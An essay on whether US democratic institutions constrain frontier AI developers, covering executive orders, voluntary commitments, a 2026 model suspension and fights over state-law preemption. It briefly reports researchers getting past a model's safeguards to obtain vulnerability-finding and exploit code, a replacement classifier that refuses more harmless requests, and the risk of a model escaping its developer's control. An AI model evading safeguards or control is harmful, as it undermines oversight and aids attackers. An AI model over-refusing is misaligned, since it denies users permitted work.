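# Whether US democratic institutions constrain frontier AI developers

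## The claim that American AI developers answer to the public

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known ones, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are all American, and their closest foreign rivals are mostly Chinese. Nationality has therefore become part of the debate about AI safety. A common argument holds that advanced AI is safer in American hands, because the United States is a democracy and companies in a democracy have to answer for what they do. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

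1. American developers answer to regulators, courts, voters and a free press.
2. When a developer does something dangerous, those institutions notice and make it stop.
3. Chinese developers answer to nothing comparable.
4. So the world is safer if American developers stay ahead.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. A company can file reports and send its executives to hearings, and still train and release its models exactly as it had planned. The claim about China also needs qualifying, because the Chinese state requires providers to register certain algorithms and AI services. However, Chinese developers do not face independent courts, competitive elections or a free press. Even if American companies are safer because they are more answerable than Chinese ones, they may still not be answerable enough for the danger at hand.

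### Who argues for democratic leadership

The best-known advocates of American leadership in AI rarely argue that American developers answer to the public. They write mostly about what governments would do with the technology.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the case for this claim in *Who will control the future of AI?* (Washington Post, July 2024). He described two futures, one in which the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI and one in which authoritarian governments use it to "cement and expand their power", and said there was no third option. He warned that if authoritarian states took the lead, they would force companies to hand over user data and would build new tools for spying and cyberattack (reprinted in OODA Loop, 2024). These claims are about Beijing and Moscow, and do not address who would stop OpenAI if it behaved dangerously. GZERO Media's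 *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* detected an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that outside oversight is what makes American AI safe.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, stated the position most fully that October in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI, scales up quickly and keeps advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition then uses military superiority as a stick and a share in the benefits as a carrot. His reason was that "AI-powered authoritarianism seems too terrible to contemplate". He came closest to the accountability argument when he remarked that political institutions in rich countries are more responsive to their citizens, but he was explaining why those citizens would get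 access to new treatments.

The third text is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, released in June 2024. According to Kannegieter's (2024) critical reply in Lawfare, Aschenbrenner believed that AI able to do most knowledge work could arrive by 2027 and that the survival of the free world was at stake. The manuscript explicitly links a lead in AI to safety, but on the grounds that a lead would provide time. One section, listed among Aalborg University's required readings, is titled "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety". Aschenbrenner also appealed to American institutions, writing that "American checks and balances have held for over 200 years" (quoted in Dubach, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*). But he expected the state to absorb the frontier laboratories into a national project by 2027 or 2028, so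 those checks would constrain a government, and would apply to AI only once private companies no longer ran it.

Someone could reject the accountability argument and still want democracies to lead because they fear what an autocracy would do with powerful AI. However, a good case against autocracy does not show that anyone is restraining the companies.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei ranked the actors most likely to misuse AI to seize power. The Chinese Communist Party came first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large datacenters, and AI companies, an entry Amodei called "somewhat awkward" to write as the head of one. Amodei argued that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, is unlikely to be enough to prevent such misuse by companies. Later that year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*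 (2026), Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for a government power to block their release, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. This suggests that Amodei does not think the government already constrains developers enough. Yet the same essay describes public worry about AI as "democratic accountability working as it should", which seems generous, because worry may lead to votes and then to laws but does not by itself oblige a company to do anything.

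### Who disputes it

The critics mostly attack the portrayal of AI development as a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) includes a conclusion by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, that the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The paper adds that China may start racing if the story takes hold. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly argues that *Situational Awareness*, by treating AI as a national security contest, helps bring about the dangerous world it describes. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy flawed even on American national security grounds.

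According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), many prominent promoters of the race story stand to gain from it through investment and permissive rules, and the actual race is mainly between companies headquartered in the United States. If that is right, the comparison with China matters less than it seems, and it matters more whether anyone outside those companies can slow one of them down.

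There is a further problem, which looks to me-too arguments about China on both sides of Congress.

At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race", the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which collects these remarks, argues that the arms-race framing has led politicians to sacrifice regulation at home. This framing undermines the claim that American AI is safe because companies answer to regulators, since it also calls for regulators to ask less of those companies so that America stays ahead. Regulation need not conflict with staying ahead. Amodei wants binding rules as well as a lead, and would protect the lead by denying China chips. But *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*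 (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, found that participants similarly left less room to criticize the industry when they tied AI to democracy and an open society.

### Could constrain, or do constrain

People often conflate the claim that American institutions could constrain a frontier developer with the claim that they do. Congress could require a licence to train large models, and a judge could order a company to withdraw a product. A list of agencies and statutes supports the claim that institutions have such powers, but showing that they constrain developers requires a case in which an institution led a developer to do something it would otherwise not have done.

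The weaker claim still has some value. A defender of the argument can reply that democracies are slow to act but then act forcefully, and that an unused power is better than none. How reassuring this is depends on timing. Amodei, who makes roughly this case for hope, also points out that AI could go from a toy to a "country of geniuses" in the several years Congress may need to pass a law.

### What it means to answer to someone

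The political scientist Mark Bovens complained that "accountability" had become a dustbin for good intentions. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, where the forum is a specific person or body. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

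Bovens holds that the last condition, the possibility of a sanction, separates being held to account from merely providing information, whether or not anyone imposes the sanction. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity or a ruined career. Transparency alone is not enough, because a company can publish a document that no particular forum is responsible for examining. *LAAF* (2026) extends the same idea to applications built on language models, and treats accountability as requiring an actor, a forum, a set of standards, a process and some consequence.

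Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, and his account fits private companies imperfectly. Voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate it to ministers and officials, and each is accountable to those who delegated the power. Nobody delegated power to OpenAI in this way, and voters can influence it only indirectly, by electing people who pass a law or direct an agency, so an election result by itself does not bind a developer. Courts, auditors, professional bodies and interest groups can also serve as forums, though Bovens doubts that interest groups can always pass judgement or impose a sanction.

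Three questions to ask of any institution follow fairly directly from the definition, and a fourth goes beyond it:

- What duty binds the developer? (Bovens's obligation.)
- Who outside the company can see a breach? (The forum cannot judge what it does not know.)
- What sanction follows?
- What decision about training, testing or release changed?

The fourth is necessary because a company can explain itself fully, hear a harsh judgement, pay a fine and carry on. Bovens separates accountability from control. Control means having power over someone, and it includes orders, laws and financial incentives that work in advance. Here, a constraint is an outside institution's power to make a developer act differently than it would have chosen to.

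It is hard to observe whether public institutions constrain a developer. As Bovens notes, actors often anticipate a bad verdict and adjust beforehand, and a lawyer who talks a company out of a risky release may leave no public trace. A company that drops a product after a lawsuit may also have wanted to drop it anyway. A court order that leaves no choice is good evidence of a constraint, and so are internal documents that give the reason for a change. A change that only follows official pressure is weaker evidence, and the lack of any public record is little evidence either way.

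### The legal and political machinery

A federal statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that Congress passes over a veto. It can impose duties directly on private companies, and it lasts until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can apply to a company only through powers the Constitution or an existing statute gives the executive branch, and the next president can revoke it without Congress, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's AI order in January 2025.

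A state can regulate a company that does business there even if the company is headquartered elsewhere. When a state law conflicts with a valid federal one, the federal law prevails. Congress can also displace state rules on a whole subject, which lawyers call preemption. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, though federal lawyers can challenge the law in court.

An attorney general is the chief law officer of a state or of the United States. The federal one heads the Justice Department and can be fired by the president, while voters elect most of the state ones. Attorneys general can investigate companies and sue them on the public's behalf, often under consumer-protection laws written long before chatbots existed, so AI developers have legal duties even without a statute on AI.

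A court that rules against a company may award damages, which the company can treat as a business expense. The court may also issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. A company that disobeys is in contempt of court and risks further penalties. Judges can grant a preliminary injunction before trial, which matters for AI because a model may be obsolete by the time a case ends.

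AI companies and their investors can also fund super PACs, and so help choose the legislators who are supposed to oversee the companies. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it is "designed and operated primarily" for their benefit, a pattern now known as regulatory capture. Companies want to use the state's power to coerce, above all to keep out competitors. They often succeed because a company with a lot of money at stake will pay for lobbying and campaigns, while an ordinary voter has little reason to learn about the rule. In AI, a testing requirement that a large developer can easily afford and a start-up cannot would fit the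 theory. Stigler allowed that regulation may also be "thrust upon" an industry, and Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that companies often fight costly rules and lose. They add that Stigler's evidence, on truck weights and occupational licences, also fits the view that regulators were serving the public, and that a rule can help both an industry and the public. A developer's support for a law is therefore poor evidence of capture, and the law's provisions are better evidence, especially any that mainly spare established companies or burden newcomers.

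### Why constraint and safety can come apart

An institution can change what a developer does without making anyone safer. If authors win a copyright case and a company has to retrain a model without their books, the court has constrained the company, but the new model may be just as useful to someone planning a cyberattack. Safety rules can also fail to reduce risk. Drawing on Anthropic's voluntary policy for managing severe risks, Amodei warns that with a rigid list of requirements, the ones that matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. A statute is also harder to revise than a company's own policy. A government may even use its power to demand fewer safeguards, particularly when it is a large customer.

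A deeper difficulty is timing. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* notes that accountability "basically takes place ex post", meaning that the forum judges the actor after it has acted. This works tolerably well for a defective product, because a verdict for the first victims protects later ones. It works much less well for an engineered pandemic or an AI system that has escaped human control, because by then it may be too late to correct much. To prevent such harms, an institution has to act before release, or the developer has to fear punishment enough to change its decision in advance.

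Developers can also act safely without any constraint. A developer may delay a model because its researchers object, because a failure would drive away customers, or because its founders fear what they are building. Such choices can go well beyond what the law requires, but the people who made them can reverse them when a competitor pulls ahead, and outsiders may have no standing to object. A good safety record at an American company is therefore not evidence that American institutions produced it. A Chinese laboratory could make the same choices for the same reasons, and few people would take that as proof that it answered to the Chinese public.

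## Federal executive orders on frontier models, 2023 to 2026

From 2023 to 2026, Congress left frontier models largely to the president. Joe Biden's October 2023 order legally required developers to report but gave the government no power to stop a release. Donald Trump's June 2026 order imposed no duties on developers, yet within a month of its signing, his administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. The text of an executive order is therefore a fairly poor guide to how much pressure developers face.

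### Biden's reporting requirement

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its legal force over companies came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government direct industry for national defense and demand information from companies. Willfully refusing such a demand is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is negligible for a frontier developer, though the prison term might worry its executives.

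The duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (individual additions and multiplications), until the Commerce Department could write a better definition. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the general threshold, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. Computing power is a crude proxy for danger, since better methods let a developer reach the same ability with less of it. But a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so the threshold can give the government early warning.

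A developer above the threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about:

- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them against theft and sabotage
- who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and how the holder secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to get harmful behavior out of a model, and what the developer had done about them.

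Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The order did not require models to pass a test, and Commerce could not block a release. The Act also kept the reports confidential, so the public could not have spotted a breach, though officials might have.

The Commerce Department never finalized a rule requiring regular reports from frontier AI developers. The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from developers, and Commerce ran a pilot survey that year. In September 2024, the department proposed requiring companies to report every quarter on covered activities they planned for the next six months. The public comment period closed in October, three months before Biden left office.

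### What Trump revoked and what carried on

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which told officials to find and undo anything done under Biden's order that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. It put no duties on developers but called for a plan, which the White House published that July as the AI Action Plan. The plan made more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies, largely about cutting regulation, building datacenters and selling American AI abroad. One recommendation was that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with the developers. In December 2025 Trump signed another order, against state AI laws.

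The revocation removed an enforceable duty to tell the government about training plans, security and test results. The loss was probably limited, because the permanent rule did not exist yet and no developer is known to have changed a model because of the order. Still, the duty was the only part of federal policy that required frontier developers to report a training run before it happened.

Biden's Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to their models before release. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but testing continued. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes nearly two years of collaboration with the government on testing before release, spanning both administrations. In May 2026 the government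 signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Testing survived the revocation because it rested on agreements rather than the order's legal force, so a developer that lost interest could presumably stop cooperating. CAISI's position is also insecure. According to Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting, a White House directive weakened the unit in June 2026, just as the administration was becoming more worried about dangerous models.

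### Did companies keep their voluntary commitments?

In July 2023, before his executive order, Biden secured eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple followed in July 2024, but xAI never signed. The signatories promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect their model weights and report publicly on safety. Trump's revocation of that order did not affect these promises, and outsiders have tried to measure how well the companies have kept them.

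Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a program to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. For each indicator, a company scored one point if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. Two of the researchers scored every case separately and agreed on about three quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

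The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but that cannot be right if eleven companies scored zero and nobody got more than two of the three available points.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute.

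These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company may guard its weights well and have good reason not to describe how, and most of the commitments did not promise publication. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they had strong commercial reasons to do anyway.

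The study mainly suggests that outsiders could not tell whether companies had kept their promises. Wang and colleagues note that the White House set up no way to monitor the commitments and no penalty for breaking them. They also recommend that companies report what they did, partly so that the public can see whether the commitments changed their behavior. That is close to asking whether the commitments constrained the companies, which cannot be answered well for the 2023 commitments.

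### The order of June 2026

The administration changed course because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that could find and exploit weaknesses in major operating systems without human help. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) recounts that Anthropic itself considered the model too dangerous for public release and chose to share it with about 50 organizations so that they could repair their software. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, when Anthropic wanted to add another 70 organizations, the White House objected, citing national security and doubts about whether the company had enough computing power to serve the government as well.

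By early May officials were discussing whether the Pentagon should safety-test any model used by federal, state or local government, Axios reported in *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Later that month the White House invited AI executives to a signing and then abruptly postponed it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). On June 2 Trump signed a nearly identical order, which mainly changed how long the government could have a model before the developer shared it with anyone else. The May draft allowed up to 90 days and the signed order up to 30, while some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

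The order, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the review in roughly this way:

1. Agencies develop a classified set of benchmarks for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and a threshold above which it counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides.
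3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of power grids, banks and the like can fix their weaknesses early.

Every step in the order that involves a developer is voluntary. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize a mandatory system of "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". If officials found something alarming in a model, the order would give them no way to stop the model's release.

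The benchmarks also cover only cyber capabilities, and the order includes no assessment of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or might resist human control. Biden's order had required developers to report a broader range of red-team results.

### Two releases the government changed

Ten days after the signing, the administration used a much stronger power. Anthropic had released two models on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners working on cyberdefense. On June 12 Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence from a single company without first making a public rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic now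 needed a licence to give any foreign national, including those it employed, access to either model. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Under the letter's terms, Americans could have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and the letter took effect at once, so the company shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic complied, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) it complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and argued that a narrow weakness should not be grounds for recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

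The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. Commerce approved Mythos 5 for some American organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the controls if the company did not meet its commitments.

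This is a clear case of constraint. The company had a legal duty, faced criminal penalties, and withdrew its models despite publicly disagreeing. It also changed the safeguards on one of them before putting it back on sale.

It is harder to say whether the suspension made anyone safer. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report. If that is right, the government took two models away from everyone over an exploit that attackers could already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but the government had given the company only verbal evidence when it ordered the suspension, and outsiders have had to rely mostly on Anthropic's account.

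The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI, without issuing a legal order, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. On June 26, OpenAI released the model to only about 20 companies. OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it did so at the government's request, and Altman wrote that the company had been planning an "open access launch". The administration cleared a broad release on July 8.

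OpenAI's chief executive said what the company had planned and why it changed, which is evidence that the request caused the delay. OpenAI probably did not feel entirely free to refuse, because the government had shut down its rival's best models two weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the launch, but not that the government would approve each customer. OpenAI complied, but objected that such a process should not become the long-term default.

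Both interventions affected who could use a finished model and when. There is no sign that either changed what a company trained or how its own staff used a model before release.

Some of Trump's allies thought this already went too far. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned that restricting access would undercut the pro-innovation strategy for beating China, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Sacks was now using the race argument against a Republican administration.

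### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They met the August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On August 4, White House staff went over the final version with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

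Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from anonymous sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework reportedly covers only state-of-the-art closed models (those whose weights the developer does not share) that pose national security risks. It does not clearly define what counts as state of the art or as a national security risk. During the 30-day review, the government must keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and log who does. Various officials carry out the review, and no single office is in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

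That last point probably matters most for safety. A model that is nearly ready for sale may already have been in use inside the company for months, where staff can have it write code or do research. If it is dangerous even without customers, for instance because it could escape the company's control, a review just before launch comes late. According to the AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook*, the leaked details do not seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety.

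Excluding open models leaves another large gap, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The framework could hardly have reached the leading Chinese open models anyway, because it depends on companies wanting to stay in the US government's "good graces", as a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But it also excludes American companies that publish their weights.

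As of September 10, the White House had still not released the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, which appears to be the latest public information on its status. By then, a coalition of groups from the left and the right had asked for the framework to be published, as Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Stan complains that the big companies have read the rules while most open-source developers have not. This looks a bit like the regulatory capture that Stigler described, though the government's treatment of Anthropic in June is hard to reconcile with the industry controlling the process.

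### Is the secrecy justified?

There is a decent case for reviewing models privately and by agreement. The most obvious advantage is speed. Biden's Commerce Department spent more than a year on a reporting rule and did not finish it, whereas in June 2026 Anthropic and the government found and tested a fix for Fable 5 in under three weeks. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks than almost anyone, and developers know their own models best, so it makes sense for them to work together without legal disputes over every test. Some secrecy is also unavoidable, because a public list of the systems a model can break into would help attackers, and a developer that knew the exact benchmarks could train its model to look safe on them.

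However, this mostly justifies keeping the tests and their results secret, not the White House withholding the procedure. Constantin notes that the framework itself is not classified. The government could reveal almost nothing to attackers and still publish who decides, how long a review lasts, how a company can appeal and which models have been reviewed. Without this information, the public cannot tell whether a review was careful or whether a decision was made for security reasons or as a political favor.

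*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the strongest version of this complaint. It argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only, since every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. It also warns that a president could quietly give one political party early access to a powerful model, or hold back a company while letting its competitor release. The think tank has long opposed Trump, and it presents these as possibilities rather than things that have happened. But it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

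Anthropic asks for something similar, in line with Amodei's call for a power to block releases. It says the June letter fell short of the transparent statutory process it wants. The courts are a weak check here because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the judicial review that applies to federal agencies.

I think the critics are right about the framework, but the federal government does have power over developers. In June 2026 the executive branch made one company withdraw its best models and got another to delay a launch. The way this power was held weakens the accountability argument, because it belonged to a handful of officials who could use it without publishing their reasons and can stop using it whenever they like.

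## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

While Congress left frontier models to the president, some states wrote their own rules. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier developers' transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from AEI, a right-leaning think tank. Since May 2025, Trump and Republican leaders in Congress have tried to override state AI laws through a budget bill, a defense bill and an executive order. None of these attempts has displaced a state frontier law. In 2026, members of both parties proposed replacing the states' duties on developers with federal ones, but Congress has not passed that either.

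### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's main tax and spending bill with a clause that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The clause exempted laws that apply to everyone, such as fraud law, but it put no federal duties on developers to replace the state laws it blocked.

Supporters chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Everything in a budget bill has to affect federal spending or revenue, so Senate Republicans rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband grants. Many Republican governors objected, as did attorneys general from both parties. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz and then backed out of it. On July 1 the Senate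 voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

That margin overstates the Senate's opposition to preemption. The compromise had already collapsed, and even Cruz, who had led the effort, voted to remove the clause. Fourteen months later he was helping to draft another bill that would override state laws. The Senate had rejected a ban that offered nothing in return, and many of the 99 senators probably still liked the idea of a single national rule.

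### The defense bill and the December order

That November, Trump asked Congress to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, which members often try to attach unrelated measures to because it almost always passes. Trump promised that with preemption in place "nobody will ever be able to compete with America". Republicans dropped the idea within weeks. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, they had persuaded Trump to hold back a draft executive order while they looked for another bill to attach preemption to. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safety laws, credited the defeat to a coalition that included state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders and unions.

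On December 11, 2025, Trump signed the order anyway. Executive Order 14365 uses several kinds of pressure on states:

- The attorney general sets up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws and refers them to the task force.
- Commerce withholds some broadband money from states with laws on that list, and other agencies consider similar conditions on their grants.
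- The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission look into whether their existing powers could displace state rules.
- White House advisers draft a law for Congress that would preempt state AI laws.

Under the order, the advisers may not propose that Congress preempt state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centers, or state rules on the government's own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions apply only to proposals to Congress, so they don't stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

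The order needed these mechanisms because it could not preempt state laws by itself. Under the Constitution, only federal statutes, treaties and the Constitution itself rank above state law. A federal agency's rule can also override state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject, and Congress has given no agency general power over AI models.

The task force therefore has to find a legal objection that existed before the order. For example, it can argue that a state law places an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that harder in 2023, when it upheld a California pork law that also affected farms in other states. The funding threat has a similar weakness, because Congress controls federal spending and agencies can attach only the conditions it allows.

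### The Colorado lawsuit

In its first known attempt after the order to have a court strike down a state AI law, the administration intervened in a lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. The law would require developers and the businesses that use their systems to take steps to prevent AI from discriminating on grounds such as race or sex. xAI had filed the suit on April 9, 2026, asking the court to block the law before it took effect on June 30, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

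The Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later. It argued in its release that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it requires companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes the motion as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

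The order named only one state law, Colorado's, but the Justice Department did not tell reporters whether the case was the task force's work, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

Early in the case, Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court rules on the company's request for an injunction, and xAI agreed to file that request after the state had finished writing its detailed rules, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. xAI therefore got temporary relief without a judge deciding that the law was invalid. The case also shows that frontier developers can use the courts to try to escape legal duties, in this instance with the federal government's support.

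The Colorado law has little to do with catastrophic risk, and there is no known federal suit against the California, New York or Illinois frontier laws. The order may have discouraged some legislators, though that would be hard to detect from outside. New York's governor still signed that state's frontier law later the same month.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

The debate changed after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) observes that the administration had until then dealt with AI safety mainly by trying to preempt state laws on it. On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which paired preemption with duties on developers.

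Obernolte's office sets out those duties in its *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework. It would also have to hire an outside organization, licensed by CAISI, to check whether it was complying and whether the framework was good enough. Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

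In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The draft does not distinguish this from preemption. It would also have preempted a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and it had no equivalent requirement.

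The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), which still called it the best chance yet for significant federal action. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reported that the House Democrats' AI commission came out against it within hours. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been skeptical of any strict requirements on companies. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that passing it as written would be worse than passing nothing because it would preempt so much state law.

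### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors spent seven weeks collecting feedback and narrowed the preemption clause, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. On July 23 they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which drops the draft's whistleblower protections and much else but goes further than the draft on catastrophic risk.

The text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and scales the duties to the developer:

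- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model it releases, and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
- A developer that also has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly independent audit. It must also send Commerce regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.
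- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months on whether its precautions are adequate.

The verifier matters because an audit only checks whether a company follows its own policy, and the policy may be weak. But the bill's test of adequacy is fairly loose. Precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier who expected enormous benefits could accept a large danger. The Commerce Department could also raise the computing threshold, but it could not lower it as training methods improve.

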